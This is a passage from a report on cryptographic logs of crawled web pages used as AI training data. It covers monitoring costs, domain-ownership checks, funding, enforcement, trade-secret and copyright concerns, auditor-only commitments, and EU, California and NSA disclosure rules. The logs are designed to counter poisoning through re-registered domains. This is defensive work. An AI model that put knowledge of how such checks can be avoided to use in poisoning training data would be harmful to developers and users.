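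Reviewers would cost much more than the log. In the same example, filtering left 5,500 alarms a month, enough work for three full-time reviewers. Assuming each costs an employer $100,000 a year, the three would cost $300,000, thirty times as much as Valsorda's log. Without the final filter, which keeps only domains whose text would pass training filters, reviewers would cost more than $1.1 million a year.

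If ten laboratories each reviewed the same alarms, they would pay for the same work ten times. A shared monitor could divide the cost and publish its verdicts, but the laboratories would have to trust its judgement. They might also disagree about harmless-looking text, and an attacker could use the published verdicts to learn which domains had passed review.

A developer would lose very little by discarding flagged text pages, but an exact hash check can reject most of the images on an old list, as it did with CC3M. The developer, not the log's operator, bears that loss and may well turn the check off.

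### Checking 37 million domains

The ownership log needs less storage than the page log but many more requests to other people's servers. The February crawl covered 37.1 million registered domains. With one RDAP query per domain, the average load would be:

| Method | Queries a second |
|---|---|
| Every domain daily | 430 |
| Every domain weekly | 61 |
| Every domain monthly | 14 |
| Zone files for generic endings, monthly queries for country domains | About 5 |

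The last row assumes that country-code domains make up 37% of crawled domains, the same share as of all registered names. This method needs the fewest queries because, of the generic names, the observer would query only those that had left the zone files and returned. Querying domains whose name servers had changed would add to the total.

Monthly checks would find most re-registrations, but sometimes only after a laboratory had started using the new owner's page. The observer could reduce the delay for domains with many crawled pages by checking them more often.

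The limits on individual servers are a bigger obstacle than the total number of queries. Registries and registrars each decide how many queries they will accept from one client. If 40% of the crawled domains were under .com, that registry would receive almost six queries a second throughout each month of checks. The overall volume is achievable, since Thottungal Valapu and colleagues collected 149 million RDAP answers for their study of outdated domain claims, about four times as many as one monthly round would need. Their total does not show how quickly any one server would answer.

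An operator could instead buy the data, as PyPI does for its users' email domains. The price is the least certain item in the budget, and the operator would need quotes for tens of millions of domains. It would also need permission to publish the results, because a licence for private checks may not cover a public log. If registries reported their own changes, most of these queries would be unnecessary.

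### Who would pay for it

The organisations that depend on certificate logs have paid for many of them. Sectigo (2019), a commercial certificate authority, announced that it was covering much of the first year's cost of a new Let's Encrypt log. When Let's Encrypt introduced its static log software, it thanked Chrome for supporting its development and Amazon's cloud division for supporting Let's Encrypt's logs. Geomys runs the Tuscolo log free of charge as a public service.

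AI laboratories would be the obvious sponsors of a crawl log, because they would use it and its cost would be tiny compared with what they spend on training. Common Crawl would be the obvious organization to submit entries, since it has the pages and has already planned to publish hashes on a blockchain. Its public index already shows which addresses it has captured, so logging them would reveal little new information.

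Common Crawl should not be the only operator, because it would then control both the pages and the record of them. A university or a web archive could run a second copy. Let's Encrypt points out that the operator of a certificate log does not need a formal audit, since outsiders can observe whether the log is available and correct, and the same would be true of a crawl log. Valsorda advises certificate log operators to plan for at least three years. A record of training data has to last much longer, so a sponsor's one-year grant would be a poor basis for it.

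### Who could insist on logging

Voluntary security measures for AI models have attracted few users. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, lets publishers sign their uploads, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies showing that under 2% of its models use this feature. PyPI dropped support for signatures on Python packages because few publishers used them and many of the signatures could not be checked. Publishers on Maven Central, the Java repository, do sign their packages, because the repository requires it.

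Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 2.3 TB of files for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, in 32 minutes, so computing time does not explain why so few publishers sign. Most probably skip signing because they face no consequences for it.

Several organisations could make unlogged data inconvenient to use, though none has the reach of a browser:

- **Sites that host datasets.** Hugging Face could refuse new web datasets without log proofs, or mark those that have them as verified. This would not affect data that a laboratory collects for itself.
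- **Makers of download tools.** The developers of img2dataset could turn hash checks on by default. Of these options, this comes closest to what browsers do, because most users keep the default settings, but it covers only link-list datasets.
- **Customers.** A government or a bank could buy only models whose developers had checked their web data against a log. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, already urges organisations to consider requiring certificates from suppliers of datasets and models. The certificates would state that the supplier's systems are free from data known to be compromised.
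- **Regulators.** They could require developers to commit to their training data in advance and open the records to inspectors.

Browsers have an advantage that none of these share, because they check every certificate when it is used and can reject it immediately. A customer can't tell from a finished model whether the developer trained it on logged pages, so the effectiveness of a customer's demand for logging depends on how well the training data is inspected.

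A practical start would be for hosts and toolmakers to enforce checks on public datasets, where anyone can see the data. Customers and regulators would have to deal with private crawls, and they would need auditors.

### Trade secrets and copyright claims

Developers have little reason to object to a log of Common Crawl's pages, because they can download it and check their own copies without revealing which pages they kept. Publishing a log of their own crawls or a list of the pages they trained on would reveal more, and they have two strong reasons to refuse.

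A public log could help a developer's competitors, because the developer's choice of sources and mixture of data can be valuable, and a list of crawled addresses would give much of that away. It could also help copyright holders sue. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, counts more than forty lawsuits against AI companies in the United States alone. To win one, a copyright holder first has to show that the developer used the work, and most developers do not disclose their datasets. An inclusion proof for a newspaper article would give the newspaper the evidence it needs to show this.

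*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have a powerful reason not to disclose fully, because they may reasonably prefer a small fine for poor disclosure to a large copyright claim. The study also distinguishes describing a dataset from letting someone ask whether a particular document is in it. Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained on their work needs the second kind of access, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it.

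The AI company xAI challenged California's disclosure law partly on trade-secret grounds. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a reference article on the law, cites legal commentators who think the trade-secret argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so their compliance is little evidence of whether they would publish billions of page records.

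### Commitments that only an auditor can open

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a tree of training data that would let a developer answer an auditor's question about the bee club's page while keeping the rest of its list private. The developer couldn't change its answer after the alarm, because the tree's root would already be public.

When a developer proves that an item is missing from an ordinary tree with sorted entries, the proof has to show the entries on either side of the gap, which can leak information. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore add a verifiable random function, a keyed calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key. The developer uses it to set each item's position in the tree, so a neighbour's position does not reveal what the item is. The developer can also prove that it calculated a position correctly without revealing the key.

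The same approach would work for a private crawl. Each day, a laboratory could log a single root covering everything its crawler had saved. Competitors would learn nothing about the pages, and the witnessed date would prevent the laboratory from fabricating a cleaner record later. Public monitors could not search those pages, so the laboratory would have to run the alarm rule itself, and an auditor would have to confirm that it had.

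An auditor would also have to check that the developer trained on all the pages in the tree and no others. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe earlier research in which a developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run and the whole dataset. Handing over the dataset defeats the purpose if the verifier is the public, but it could be acceptable if the verifier is an auditor bound to secrecy. Other researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs that can show training was done correctly without revealing the data. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, no such system has yet scaled to large models at a reasonable cost.

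Private commitments therefore address worries about competitors much better than worries about lawsuits. A court could order a developer to open its commitment, and the developer could no longer say that it had kept no reliable record. Courts can already demand training data, so the added risk may be modest, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to want a permanent index of possible evidence. A developer that had licensed its data or removed disputed works would have more to gain, since it could prove that a particular work was not in its training data.

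### What disclosure rules ask for

Rules in the EU and California require developers to describe their training data, but not to provide hashes of it. The US-led security guidance recommends hashes but is voluntary.

| | EU template | California law | Security guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Any organisation that chooses to follow it |
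| Information about web data | Crawler names, months of collection and largest domains | Sources or owners, data types and collection period | Origin of the data and every later change |
| Asks for hashes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation | None |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers must name large public datasets, a category that includes Common Crawl's snapshots. For their own crawls, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

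The summary would help little in tracing a repurchased domain. A club site with 25 pages would probably not be on the list. Even if it were, the list gives only the domain name, and the summary gives the collection period only in months and for the whole crawl. If that period ran from January to September 2026, nobody could tell whether the developer had collected the bee club's own pages or the new owner's.

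The template leaves out details of individual works to protect trade secrets. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled it in correctly, and has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2026, but it will not check whether a model was trained on a specific work. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they collected content from a given domain. This would also help a monitor if developers answered the same requests from people investigating poisoning.

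California's law requires developers to document twelve things about their training data, listed in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. They include whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it and when the developer first used it. Developers can give the number of items in the dataset as a general range. Shen and colleagues note that the law names no agency to enforce it, and the most likely route is the state's general law against unfair competition. Their comparison with food labels suggests that disclosures can be inaccurate when nobody checks them. In 1994, US regulators found that 48% of the products they sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agencies later stopped verifying labels by random sampling.

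The security guidance comes much closer to describing a log. NSA tells curators to attach a cryptographic hash to all the raw data that a dataset refers to, and users to discard anything that fails the check. It also recommends a signed, append-only record of changes, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data," and digital signatures that can resist quantum computers, which makes sense for records that may need checking decades later. These signatures are larger than current ones, but a crawl log's operator could sign records in batches, so the extra size would hardly matter.

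The guidance is more pessimistic about web crawls because they have no original curated view to which anyone could attach hashes. This is true in the sense that nobody has vouched for the pages, but a crawler can still hash what it received, and a log can prove when that hash existed. The guidance advises organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" is available. A log with monitors could supply part of that infrastructure, but it would not vet the data.

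The EU's existing template has optional fields for additional information, and developers who wanted to go further could use one to publish the root of their training data and the log checkpoint they had checked against. The Commission has said that it will review the template as technology changes, so it could later make such a field compulsory. A root is 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the pages beneath it, which would help answer any objection from developers that the AI Act calls for a summary that is not technically detailed.
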